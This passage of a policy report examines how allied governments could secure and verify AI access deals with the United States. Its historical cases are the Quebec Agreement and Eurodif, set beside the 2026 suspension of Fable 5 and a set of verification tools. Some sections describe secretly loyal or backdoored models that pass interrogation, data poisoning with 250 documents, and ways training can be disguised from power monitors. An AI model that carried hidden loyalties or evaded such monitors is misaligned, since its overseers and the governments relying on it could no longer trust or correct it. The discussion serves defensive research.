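Britain gave up both in talks that ended in January 1948. Lovett (1948) reported the result to Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*. For two years the United States would get all the ore from the Belgian Congo, the main source. It would also get 250 tons already on their way to Britain, and most of the British stockpile would go abroad. The consent clause was dropped. In return, the three countries would exchange information on agreed subjects, as far as American law allowed. Lovett called this exchange "heavily loaded in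 our favor", and Arneson later acknowledged that the Americans had shared less than Britain wanted.

The British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any ore. By Lovett's account, they changed their minds when the Americans argued that no Western country could feel secure if American bomb production slowed down. Britain was also waiting for Congress to approve the Marshall Plan, and Senator Vandenberg, one of the consent clause's strongest opponents, chaired the committee that would consider the plan. An ally that relies on the host for defence and money will find it very hard to withhold something the host badly wants, even when it has a legal right to refuse.

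The consent clause would probably never have stopped an American president. Britain used it once, in July 1945, when its representative on the joint committee agreed to the bombing of Japan. But if it had still been in force in late 1950, during the Korean War, Attlee could at least have cited it when press reports suggested that Truman was considering using the bomb in China.

Attlee flew to Washington to ask for reassurance. Jessup (1950) noted in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* that Truman promised not to use the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down wouldn't make it any better. By the next day his advisers had weakened the promise, and the official communiqué expressed only a desire to keep the prime minister informed. American officials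 then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own.

### How Britain got back in

Britain responded to losing American help by building its own bomb. A cabinet sub-committee made the decision on 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act came into force, and Britain carried out its first test in October 1952. The wartime partnership still helped after the United States stopped sharing new information, because British scientists remembered what they had learned at Los Alamos. However, they knew too little about some subjects, such as plutonium metallurgy.

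American opinion was slow to change. In a September 1949 poll, 72% of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England, and a few months later the British authorities found that Klaus Fuchs, another British scientist at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Congress amended the Act in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The Mutual Defence Agreement, signed that July and still in force, allowed the two countries to exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

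The 1958 agreement shows that a host can make a durable promise to share a strategic technology. By then Britain had its own weapons research to trade, and Congress had changed the law to permit the exchange, giving the agreement a legal basis that the wartime promises had lacked. But restoring cooperation took twelve years, and an AI partner would probably not have that long. It might also be unable to catch up as Britain did. The physics of the first atomic bomb didn't change while Britain worked on it, but by the time a country had copied today's best AI model, the leading labs would have built better ones.

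### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Iran's claim looks stronger, because it had lent money and owned shares. Eurodif was a consortium that France set up in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden to enrich uranium for nuclear power stations. Sweden withdrew, and in 1975 the Shah's government took over its 10% stake. Iran held this stake indirectly, through its 40% share of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. It also lent $1 billion towards the plant, at Tricastin in southern France, and another $180 million in 1977. The loans gave it the right to buy a tenth of the plant's output.

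In this case the partner, Iran, changed its mind before the host, France. After the 1979 revolution, the new Iranian government abandoned much of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for the loan back. Eurodif wanted compensation for the lost orders, and the loan stayed in France while the two sides argued. When Iran revived its nuclear programme in the 1980s, it wanted the uranium again, but France refused to supply it.

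The dispute took more than ten years to settle. Groups close to Iran held French hostages in Lebanon for much of that time, and many people in France suspected a connection. France made its first repayment, of about $330 million, in November 1986, while trying to free the hostages. Under the final settlement of 1991, Iran recovered about $1.6 billion in all and remained an indirect shareholder, but it still didn't get any uranium. France argued that the supply contract had expired in 1990, during the dispute.

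Iran got back $420 million more than it had lent, but by 1991 American consumer prices were about two and a half times what they had been in 1975, so in real terms it recovered little more than half of its money.

Iran's shares and loan gave it a claim to money, which negotiators could settle by agreeing on a sum. But Iran had no practical way to get the uranium, because the French government could forbid the delivery. A government with shares in a leading lab would run the same risk.

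Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The argument is convenient for a government that has other reasons to want enrichment, and it leaves out Iran's own cancellation. But Iran and Britain both responded to a cut-off by building their own capability, which a host usually wants to avoid.

### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyberdefence. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model.

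The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, effective immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

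Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. If that is right, American officials could cut off every foreign user without publishing a new rule or warning any ally.

The letter didn't explain the security concern, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same code. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers considered the safeguards extremely strong, both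 before and after Anthropic improved them.

*Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 15 June that British officials had lobbied several parts of the American government for an exemption. A day later, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) cited a source who saw "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. American officials expected to lift the restrictions for the whole world if they lifted them at all. Britain did not regain access earlier than other foreign countries, even though it had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch and is one of America's closest allies.

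Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, complained that the country had lost the most advanced AI in the world through "a decision taken in another country". The government could do little else, because it had no agreement with Washington that the order breached and couldn't reasonably blame Anthropic for obeying American law.

### What Washington got for lifting them

Access returned in stages, first to American users. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic confirms that these were American organisations. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos. The withdrawal letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5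 and Mythos 5* (2026), removed the licence requirement even for foreigners inside the United States.

The US government gained from the episode. Anthropic promised it earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, quick warnings about serious misuse and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic announced no equivalent commitments to the allied governments that had also lost access.

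Foreign customers lost Fable 5 for 19 days, more than a fifth of its time as Anthropic's newest general model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company released Fable's successor on 1 September, only 84 days after the original. In an intelligence explosion, the same delay could do them much more harm.

The government has not required a licence for these models since June, but in July the White House still had a large informal say in who received new ones. When Anthropic released new versions in September, Fable 5.1 went on general sale and Mythos 5.1 again went only to vetted partners.

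Partner governments might be better off with a formal licensing system, even though it sounds stricter. Under published rules, an ally could learn how to qualify, apply in advance and challenge a refusal. It can do none of this when officials privately tell a company what they want. In its June statement, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process. Allies have good reason to ask for such a process too.

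### Britain's testers lose their early access

The AI Security Institute's early access to new models depends on voluntary agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading labs said they would let governments test new models, but they signed no binding contract, and no British law requires them to cooperate.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had checked them (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). On 9 September Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, which Stan, citing Bloomberg, identifies as Mythos. It isn't clear how much the request influenced Anthropic, but the company had a strong reason to avoid another dispute, because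 it had lost the use of its two best models in June after an order it considered unjustified.

Britain had even less recourse than in June. It couldn't challenge an order, because the White House had only made a request, and it couldn't sue Anthropic for breaking a voluntary agreement. Narayan lobbied for a reversal, according to the Telegraph. On 12 October he announced that the institute would keep its early access after all, and said he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models. He partly credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles.

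When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His caution was sensible. Neither government has announced a binding agreement, so the White House could make the same request before the next release.

The institute also can't make up for testing it missed before a release. A customer who loses a model for three weeks can start using it again, but testers who receive a model after its release have lost the chance to find dangers beforehand. If a lab releases a new model every three months, a one-month dispute can easily cover the whole period when testing would have been most useful.

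Britain succeeded in October after failing in June, perhaps because the White House could drop an informal request without admitting it had been wrong about a security threat. The United States also benefits from the institute's work. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, and American officials would find it costly to replace.

### Why the partners had so little recourse

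| Case | What the partner had supplied | What it lost | For how long | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Early research and scientists | Most technical information, then the right of consent | About 12 years for information; permanently for consent | Wide nuclear cooperation from 1958 |
| Eurodif | $1.18 billion in loans | A tenth of the plant's enriched uranium | Permanently | About $1.6 billion |
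| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers' payments and some safety testing | Use of both models | 19 days for Fable | The same access to Fable |
| British testing | Expertise and test results | Early access to at least one model | About a month | Early access to later models |

In every case the partner had already delivered most of what it had to offer, which is Fearon's commitment problem in practice. Britain couldn't take back the 1941 research it had shared with the United States. Iran had paid for the plant before it produced anything. The AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic improve Fable's safeguards before the government cut Britain off from the model.

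The people who broke the promises were usually not the ones who had made them. Roosevelt promised cooperation and Congress forbade it. After the Shah made his deal with France, Iran went through a revolution and France through several governments. In 2026 the White House and the Commerce Department took away access that the labs had promised. A partner should therefore expect to deal with officials who may never have read the original deal and feel no personal obligation to honour it.

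Host governments cited national security, and the concern was sometimes real. Nunn May and Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union, so Congress was right that sharing with Britain carried risks. The June order looks much harder to justify on the public evidence. But any government will want to keep the power to act when it thinks a technology is dangerous, and is unlikely to sign an agreement that takes this power away completely.

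The June order lasted less than three weeks, but it also hurt American businesses and one of America's most valuable companies. Congress's ban on sharing atomic secrets did little harm to American voters and lasted twelve years. This suggests that a partner is safer if cutting it off would also hurt people in the host country, which is one advantage of compute-for-access deals. The evidence is thin, though, and the White House gave way on the September request within about a month even though the request mainly hurt Britain.

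### Terms that might have helped

Congressional approval would have addressed the Quebec Agreement's most obvious weakness. Congress could still have changed its mind, since under American law a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, but it would have had to break the promise knowingly. However, Congress would almost certainly have rejected the consent clause in 1943 if it had known about it. Churchill may have had to choose between a secret promise and no promise, and the secret one at least got British scientists into Los Alamos.

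More precise wording would have been easier to get. The phrase "full and effective cooperation" was so vague that Truman and Attlee could both sign it and mean different things. The institute's agreements could state exactly what a lab must give it. For instance, they could say that British testers will receive every new frontier model at least four weeks before release, on the same day as American testers and with the same safeguards switched off. A lab could still refuse, but there would be no dispute about whether it had.

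A contract with only the lab would have been nearly useless in June, because commercial contracts normally excuse a party that must obey a legal order. In September, when Anthropic was free to turn down a White House request, a binding contract with Britain could have helped by giving it a respectable reason to refuse. Contracts with labs therefore protect a partner against informal pressure from the host government, which has been common since June, but give it little protection against formal orders.

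Protection against orders has to come from the host government. The Commerce Department could issue licences in advance to named foreign bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, and agree that these would survive any general restriction unless officials revoked them individually and gave reasons. The June order applied to Britain because it covered every foreigner. If the institute had held an advance licence, the department would have had to decide that British government testers in particular were a danger. It might still have done so, but that would have been much harder to justify, and the department showed on 26 June that it could exempt selected organisations.

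The host and partner could also limit how long a suspension lasts. An agreement might allow the host to stop access immediately for security reasons, but require it to tell the partner why within a week and to restore access after 30 days unless it had identified a specific danger. The June controls would have met the time limit but not the requirement to explain, judging by how little Anthropic itself had heard. The agreement should also extend its term by the length of any suspension. Otherwise a host could wait for the contract to run out, as the Eurodif contract did.

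Compensation would be of limited help. Iran got its money back, but inflation had consumed much of its value. Interest linked to prices would have fixed that, but no sum would have supplied the uranium. A country cut off from the best AI during an intelligence explosion would have the same problem, since it might not be able to buy an equivalent anywhere. A large enough penalty could still deter the host, but few governments would agree in advance to be fined that much for protecting their own security.

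Britain's best opportunity was probably its uranium. It could have offered to ship the ore quarterly, with each shipment exchanged for information on an agreed subject, and stopped shipping whenever the information stopped. Instead it gave up most of its stockpile in exchange for cooperation that depended on American law and goodwill. With instalments, Britain would still have depended on the United States for defence and aid, and American negotiators would have resisted the arrangement. But they might have accepted it because they wanted the ore urgently.

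## How could the promises be checked and enforced?

Trading in instalments helps only if the partner can tell whether it has received what it was promised. Britain could have counted the technical papers it received for each shipment of uranium. A partner government in an AI deal would have to find out what happens inside data centres it doesn't control. It would want to know how much compute the lab uses and for what, which model is running, what is in that model's specification, and whether the model has a hidden loyalty to someone.

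Researchers are closest to answering the question about compute and furthest from answering the one about loyalty. This is unfortunate for middle powers, because a model secretly loyal to the host's leaders could undo most other safeguards.

### How much compute, and for what?

Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could monitor them and the supply of AI chips with existing technology. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that one H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Companies also usually announce such sites. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests using satellite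 images and suppliers' records, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. A government might accept a data centre that runs finished models for customers but object if the operator secretly trained a new one there. The site's power use could reveal training, because it rises and falls about once a second as thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results.

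Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In simulations, their method detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a 1% false alarm rate. The best of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73% of recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

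False alarms would still be a nuisance. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so with a false-alarm rate of 1% per period, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. The full-day test has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or roughly one false alarm every ten days across 100 honest sites. The method also reacts to other work with a similar rhythm, and nobody has yet tried it on a real data centre.

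The evidence is better for a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into one Nvidia chip for 23.4 hours. A monitor trained on a reference recording of permitted work flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it depended on the reference containing only permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28-minute recording used to set the alarm's sensitivity, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to control the chip while they made the reference, and they would need to know that the method works for models far larger than the small one Kimpson used.

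Another approach is to record what enters and leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that would sit on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data, and send only these to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some at random, and the lab would have to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. If a fraction f of the lab's records were false, the chance of finding at least one in k random checks would be:

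1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching a lab that had falsified one record in a thousand. Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with rerunning some of the work, using a rack of Nvidia chips.

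Rerunning secret work requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order". No one can reliably find small undeclared sites either, and these are becoming more useful. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years.

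The same draft agreement would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, because remote checks are still too easy to evade. A partner government would have to post its own people inside American data centres, with American permission.

Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. The blogger David (in Somerville) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the tools aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down. A partner government with more modest aims could start with power meters and resident inspectors, and add the other tools as engineers finish them.

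### Which model is running?

The weights of a finished model don't change, so anyone who can compute their hash can tell whether a lab has swapped the model for another. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists periodic checks of this kind among its defences. The partner needs some assurance that the hash comes from the machine serving its users, not from a clean copy the lab keeps for inspections.

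Confidential computing lets a chip run a model in a sealed area, protect the area's contents from the machine's owner, and issue a signed statement of what it is running. Recent Nvidia chips support it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) thinks it could already let customers confirm which model is answering them. He describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data.

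Labs don't yet offer ordinary customers a confidential service for running their models. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents one, and that Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but don't extend it to the models they offer online. Providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required such a service. A purely mathematical proof that the right model produced an answer wouldn't rely on the chip. But *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that such proofs take hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters, and proposes checking a small random sample of the calculation instead.

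A model with the right weights can still behave differently if its operator adds hidden instructions, filters or other settings. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) argues that outsiders can't generally tell from a model's answers how its operator is steering it. It proposes that operators also publish fingerprints of those settings and keep a tamper-evident log of changes, so that auditors could compare them with the declared policy.

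The remaining gap is security against a powerful state. Companies designed confidential computing for commercial use, and Harack warns against relying on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. It might be good enough for a British hospital that wants to confirm it is getting the model it paid for, but a British general who worries that the US government has tampered with a military model would need something stronger.

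### What does the specification say?

Anyone can read a published model specification and object to a loyalty written into it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may be able to deal with such open loyalties.

Publication helps less if the host's armed forces use a special version with its own specification. Partners could ask to read that document in confidence and keep a hash of it. They would then know if the lab later showed them a different text, but not whether the lab had used the original.

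Connecting the document to the model is a problem for future research. Amodo's list of claims worth verifying includes the claim that a lab is training a model with agreed code and data. Banerjee and Aarne explain why this is much harder than checking a finished model. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare them with. Training also contains random variation, so an auditor who repeats a run may get a different result even if no one cheated. A full record of every step would allow closer checking but would probably require an impractical amount of storage.

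No known method guarantees that a model will follow its specification, as the AI Security Institute has told the British government. Auditors can only test how the model behaves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading American companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Allied governments could ask to see the auditors' reports, which would be much quicker than negotiating to send their own inspectors.

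### Does the model have a hidden loyalty?

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling the people who use or inspect it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* mentions that in July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 checked Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. From the outside this resembled a secret loyalty, but xAI said it hadn't intended the behaviour.

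The *Research Agenda* also describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger gave small models narrow loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for.

Auditors do better against some other hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for practice, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator was most successful with tools that helped it question the models, but Banerjee and Aarne consider questioning inadequate for national security and have more hope for examining the weights directly. These positions are compatible, because questioning may be the best method available and still miss a loyalty that a competent intelligence service had carefully hidden.

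Checking the training data is no easier. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. A filter that removed 99.9% of such documents would force an attacker to plant about 250,000, still a tiny fraction of the text labs train on. Close monitoring of a model in use can limit it to minor misbehaviour, but someone with access to the training process might corrupt the monitor too.

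Nobody can currently show that a frontier model has no secret loyalty. The problem is worse for a partner government than for the host, because the host can pressure the lab and may itself want the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and having them check each other's work. But if those developers are all American, the same government has power over all of them. A British agency would get a more independent check by adding a downloadable model from another country.

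### Splitting the weights among nine governments

Partners have less need to verify what the host does if it can't run the model without their consent. Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the nine founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. MacAskill adds the condition "if technically feasible", and his draft treaty doesn't include the rule.

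Cryptographers have known how to do the splitting since 1979. The method, threshold secret sharing, is easiest to follow with three governments, any two of which can recover a secret number. Suppose the number is 5. A dealer draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 5 and has a randomly chosen slope, say 2:

y = 5 + 2x

The dealer gives each government one point on the line, (1, 7), (2, 9) or (3, 11), and destroys the original. Any two points fix the line. The governments holding (1, 7) and (3, 11) can together calculate its slope, (11 − 7) ÷ (3 − 1) = 2. They then go back from x = 1 to x = 0 and get 7 − 2 = 5, the secret. A government that has only (1, 7) can't work out the secret, because a line through that point can cross the vertical axis anywhere. With a slope of 7 the secret would be 0, and with a slope of −93 it would be 100. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single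 point reveals nothing about the secret.

For a six-of-nine rule, the dealer would use a curve in place of the line:

y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The secret k would be the key that decrypts the weights. The curve has six unknown numbers, so any six points determine it, but five points reveal nothing about k. Every government could store a complete encrypted copy of the weights and its own point.

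The United States would hold only one point, so it would need five partners to unlock the weights. Any six of the other eight founders, all US allies, could unlock the weights without it. They could also run the model, since half of the project's compute would be on allied territory. Any four founders could stop the others from unlocking the weights by refusing to cooperate.

Washington might reject the plan because of those 28 groups, but a small change would give it a veto. The dealer could choose two numbers that add up to the key, give one to the United States, and split the other among the eight allies so that any five of them could recover that number. The United States would still need five allies to recover the key, and no group of allies could recover it alone.

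The protection is strongest for a model in storage. To run a model, an operator normally has to decrypt its weights and load them into the chips. With half the project's compute in the United States, decrypted copies would probably be there almost all the time. American officials could take over a data centre and copy the weights, after which the other governments' points would be worthless. Confidential computing would make this harder, but the attacker would be the sort of state that Harack thinks could defeat it.

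The lab that trains the model also has the weights before anyone encrypts them, and it could keep a copy or come under pressure to hand one over. Amodo is working on ways to wipe a machine's memory, which might help inspectors confirm that a particular computer had kept nothing, but there could still be copies on computers they didn't know about. The founders could reduce the danger by training and running the newest models only in allied countries, but this would make the project much less attractive to the United States.

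### Who could press a kill switch?

MacAskill's plan would give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches for data centres, but it doesn't specify whether one leader could shut a data centre down or several would have to agree. His draft treaty leaves out both the kill switches and the splitting of the weights.

The choice matters a lot. To illustrate the trade-off with made-up numbers, suppose each of the nine governments has a 2% chance per year of wrongly deciding to shut the project down, perhaps because of bad intelligence, and their mistakes are independent.

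| Governments needed for a shutdown | Chance of a mistaken shutdown in a year | Allies the United States must win over to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 8 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 6 | Almost zero | 3 |

Requiring two or three governments to agree before the switch is used seems sensible. If one can act alone, mistakes are likely, but if six have to agree, the United States can make the switch useless by frightening or bribing only three allies, and it has plenty of ways to do so. Mistakes would be more common than the table suggests, because the same false report could convince several governments at once. They would do less damage if the switch first paused a data centre for a day or two while inspectors investigated.

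A government that could switch off the AI used by American hospitals and companies might threaten to do so during an unrelated trade dispute. Requiring a second government to agree to any shutdown would weaken that threat. The switch would also be a target for hackers from countries outside the project.

The hardest problem is that the host controls the building. If the switch depends on a message from abroad, American soldiers or engineers could cut the cable. A better design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received permission from the partners, so that cutting the cable would shut down the data centre. But the host could try to alter the chips. Scher considers this a major security problem for any safeguard built into chips that a hostile state owns. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique could rule out tampering with chips during design or manufacture.

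A kill switch could still be useful as an alarm. If the United States had to send people into a data centre to disable it, resident inspectors might notice and warn the other governments, which could shut down the half of the compute on their own territory. This would hurt the project, but it wouldn't recover any weights the United States had already copied.

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson suggests a more forceful version, in which kill switches secure an exchange of chips for access to AI. If America withdrew the access, its allies could destroy its data centres. He credits the AI Futures Project with the idea, and mentions a related one of putting data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. He expects governments to consider this only once they have understood what superintelligence would mean. It is hard to imagine today's allies attacking American data centres over lost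 access to AI, but they might be more willing if they believed they were about to lose their independence for good.

### An AI that refuses to help dominate other states

Davidson's last safeguard is an American superintelligence that would refuse to help crush other states. He suggests first asking only that powerful military AI obey international law. He also mentions a more generous version, in which the superintelligence would ensure that other countries kept equal access to the best AI.

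In the optimistic case, the United States loses only the ability to conquer countries it presumably doesn't want to conquer. In return, other countries trade with it, leave its data centres alone and don't threaten nuclear war. Middle powers become much weaker relative to the United States, but their citizens are free and very rich by today's standards.

One reason for pessimism is that people can change software. The promise would be binding only if no future American government could undo it by retraining the AI, passing new laws or sending in the army. Preventing that would amount to giving an AI permanent military and political power, and nobody could correct its designers' mistakes. A country that did this could hardly also sign the Manchester Compact, whose central principle is that humans must always retain control.

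Checking the model would then not be enough to verify the promise. Inspectors might confirm the weights, rerun the training and see the AI refuse every order to attack an ally, but this would only show how the AI behaves today. To know whether the promise would last, they would have to predict what would happen if a future president ordered the army to replace the AI. The answer would depend on which side controlled the weapons and power stations, which orders the soldiers obeyed, and what other AI systems the government had. No technical test can settle this question, which Davidson compares to asking "who would win this civil war".

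He thinks the realistic path would be for the United States to hand over control gradually, with no clear moment after which it could no longer take that control back. This would be politically easier than a sudden transfer, but allies would not know when, if ever, they were safe.

A weaker version seems more useful. If the AI refused and the United States needed six months and an enormous training run to replace it, its allies would have six months to respond. Power meters might detect the run. Humans would keep ultimate control, but the refusal would delay the United States and warn its allies. However, removing a refusal might take far less compute than training a new model, in which case the warning might never come. A hidden loyalty would be worse, because a model could refuse such orders in every test and still obey them when they came from whoever it was secretly loyal to.

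### Penalties outside the technology

If the host breaks its promises anyway, the partners have to penalize it. MacAskill's draft treaty would take away the benefits of any outside country that lost its good standing. This could punish Brazil severely, but it would do little to restrain the United States, which would supply many of those benefits. The draft also counts enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself.

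Allies would have to fall back on withholding what the host needs, above all chips and the machines that make them. Algorithmic progress would make this less effective. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, then two years after a cut-off the host could do with its existing chips what would have taken nine times as many at the time of the cut-off. In a fast intelligence explosion, an embargo on new chips might hardly matter. A superintelligence might also help the host build its own chipmaking machines.

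The politics are difficult even before that. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that Japan, South Korea, Britain and six other countries joined the United States in November 2026 in signing a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer. A threat by any of them to redirect chips to China would fit badly with that commitment. The Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines, isn't among the signatories Combs lists.

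Other penalties would weaken for different reasons. MacAskill suggests that allies could forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, which would hurt now but much less once AI did most of the research. Allies could also close their markets to American AI. Labs with many foreign customers would lose revenue, but a country that produced nearly all of the world's output would need those customers less. *An International Agreement* starts with diplomacy and sanctions and allows states to escalate to disrupting a dangerous AI project. But sabotage gets harder as the target's AI gets better at defending its computers, and more dangerous as the target becomes better able to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence would probably last longest, if Fearon is right that even superintelligence couldn't reliably disarm a nuclear power, but most of the likely partners have no nuclear weapons.

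This is Fearon's commitment problem again, because the host has the most to gain from breaking the deal when its partners are least able to punish it. Partners can reduce the problem by getting more of what they were promised early. Half of the joint project's compute would be on allied territory from the beginning, so the United States would need to use force abroad to take it back. A government with a simpler access deal could ask for a copy of the lab's current model to run in a secure data centre at home. The copy would keep essential services running after a cut-off, but it would be outdated within months unless the host kept sending newer models.

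## Could the United States and China make such a deal?

America's allies would struggle to punish the United States for breaking a promise. China would be better placed to do so because it has nuclear weapons, leading labs of its own and spies who might be able to sabotage American data centres. But the two governments trust each other far less than allies do, and neither wants to pay for the other's labs. In a deal between them, each would mostly be promising to slow or stop its own labs on condition that the other did the same.

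### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to share control of a technology with a rival, even though it was ahead. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. Under his plan, an international authority would own or manage every mine and factory that could supply material for a bomb, and would inspect all countries for secret work. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

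Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and it went no further.

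The order mattered because neither side trusted the other to complete the second step. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while America still had the only bombs, and Gromyko's would have made America give up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The Soviet Union also expected a UN majority friendly to America to use the new powers against it. And Stalin had little reason to accept second place permanently, because he expected to catch up soon. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and it succeeded four years later.

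The order of steps would be easier to agree on for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because both countries have advanced labs and could declare their chips and slow down on the same day. They would still have to agree on who judges violations, and China may expect to catch up, as the Soviet Union did.

### Plan A: slow down together

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes such a deal year by year. In the scenario, the two countries begin the deal in 2029. The AI Futures Project says superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without it.

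Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, explained its four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two governments would forbid intelligence explosions, so AI would keep improving but at a more ordinary pace. Labs would publish how they train their models, but not the weights or their customers' conversations. The slower pace and the openness would let companies in other countries catch up. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since the deal began.

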